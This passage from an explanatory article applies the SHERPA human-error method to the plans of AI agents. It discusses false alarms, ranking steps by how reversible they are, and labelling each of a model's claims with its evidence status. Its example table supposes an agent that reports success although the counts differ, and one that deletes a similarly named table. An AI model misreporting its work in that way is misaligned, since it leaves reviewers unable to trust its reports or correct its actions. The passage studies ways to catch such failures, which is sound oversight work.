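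They eliminated the invalid factor lists by having a program without a language model choose the contributing factors and the language model write only the narrative. The same approach is useful for SHERPA. An ordinary program could create the 281 rows from the classes of the steps, so that a language model couldn't skip an error mode or invent a new one. The language model would only judge whether each error was credible and explain why.

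#### No trial of SHERPA itself

There seems to be no published trial of a language model running SHERPA, and no such trial with HEIST or TAFEI is well known. The article by Human Reliability instead describes a person using SHERPA to examine work that AI systems share.

The related trials suggest that a language model would produce a complete and plausible table at almost no cost. They give no good reason to trust its judgements of which errors are credible, the part of SHERPA that takes skill. The trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so the percentages may understate what current models can do, but it would take a new trial to find out.

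Such a trial would not be difficult. Researchers could give a model the plans from several hundred recorded agent runs, ask it to predict the errors, and count hits and false alarms as Stanton and Baber did with the chocolate machine. The set would have to include successful runs to show how often the model predicts errors in plans that work. Researchers could also give the model one group of plans without the error modes, to find out whether SHERPA's list helps.

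### False alarms in large numbers

Suppose that 25 of the 281 possible errors are real risks, and that a model finds 20 of them but also wrongly flags 51 of the other 256, about a fifth. Its sensitivity index would be 0.80, better than the students achieved at the chocolate machine, but only 28 per cent of its 71 flags would be right. At 20 plans a day, a reviewer would have 1,420 flags to read, which would take nearly 24 hours at a minute each. That is three-quarters less work than checking every possible error, but still too much for one person. A reviewer who finds that most flags are wrong may also start to dismiss them without reading them.

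Grouping the flags would help, as it did for the 39 helicopter errors. If 12 flags all concern the agent's access to the wrong table, the reviewer needs only one entry listing the affected steps. A program can also settle some questions without a person or a language model. If it looks up the agent's permissions and finds that the agent can't delete anything other than the old table, it can close every question about deleting the wrong one.

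A better way to save time is to sort the steps by consequence first. If only five of the 20 actions are impossible to undo, and three of the checks protect them, a person could answer the 68 questions about those eight steps in just over an hour and leave the other 213 to the model. The sorting has to be reliable, because a dangerous step misclassified as harmless gets little attention. Fixed rules, such as treating every deletion, payment and outside message as irreversible, are safer than having a model classify the steps, particularly if the same model wrote the plan.

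Records of past errors can help with the ranking. Irshad and Walsh (2024), in *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, used language software to group thousands of accident records by topic, and experts then interpreted the groups. They identified 14 human errors in aviation and nine in railways, including three common to both. A company could do the same with its agents' logs and put errors that have already happened at the top of the list. It should also include errors that somebody caught in time, which accident reports leave out.

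### What the reviewer should still see

The five real risks the model missed are harder to deal with than the false alarms because they are among the 210 rows it rejected. A reviewer who read 30 of those rows at random would have only about a 54 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five. It makes more sense to read every rejected row for the irreversible steps and a small sample of the others.

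The reasons for the model's answers also need to be visible. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, warns that a polished paragraph can hide a rating with no evidence behind it. He proposes that each claim should carry a status, such as "unsupported" or "analyst judgement required", and that the analysis should stop when a necessary document is missing. This is a proposal for nuclear analyses and he reports no trial of it, but the labels suit SHERPA well:

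| Step and mode | Model's answer | Status | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4, C3: agent compares the old table with itself | Credible, because the plan doesn't name the tables | Supported by the plan | Has both names added to step 4 |
| Step 5, I2: agent reports success although the counts differ | Possible | Analyst judgement required | Decides whether software should send the message |
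| Step 6, A6: agent deletes a table with a similar name | Not credible, because the agent can delete only one table | Unsupported: nobody supplied the permissions | Gets the list of permissions |
| Step 6, A5: agent misaligns something | None | Not applicable | Nothing |

The entry for A6 is the most valuable. Without the status column, the model's answer would look like a good reason to reject the error, and the row would disappear. Hildebrandt also suggests testing the set-up on cases where a document has been removed and the right response is to report the gap. A company could remove the list of permissions from a few plans each month and check whether the model reports that it is missing.

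The reviewer should read the goal and the whole sequence of steps before looking at the flags, because a missing step, such as the website switch in the database plan, produces no flags.
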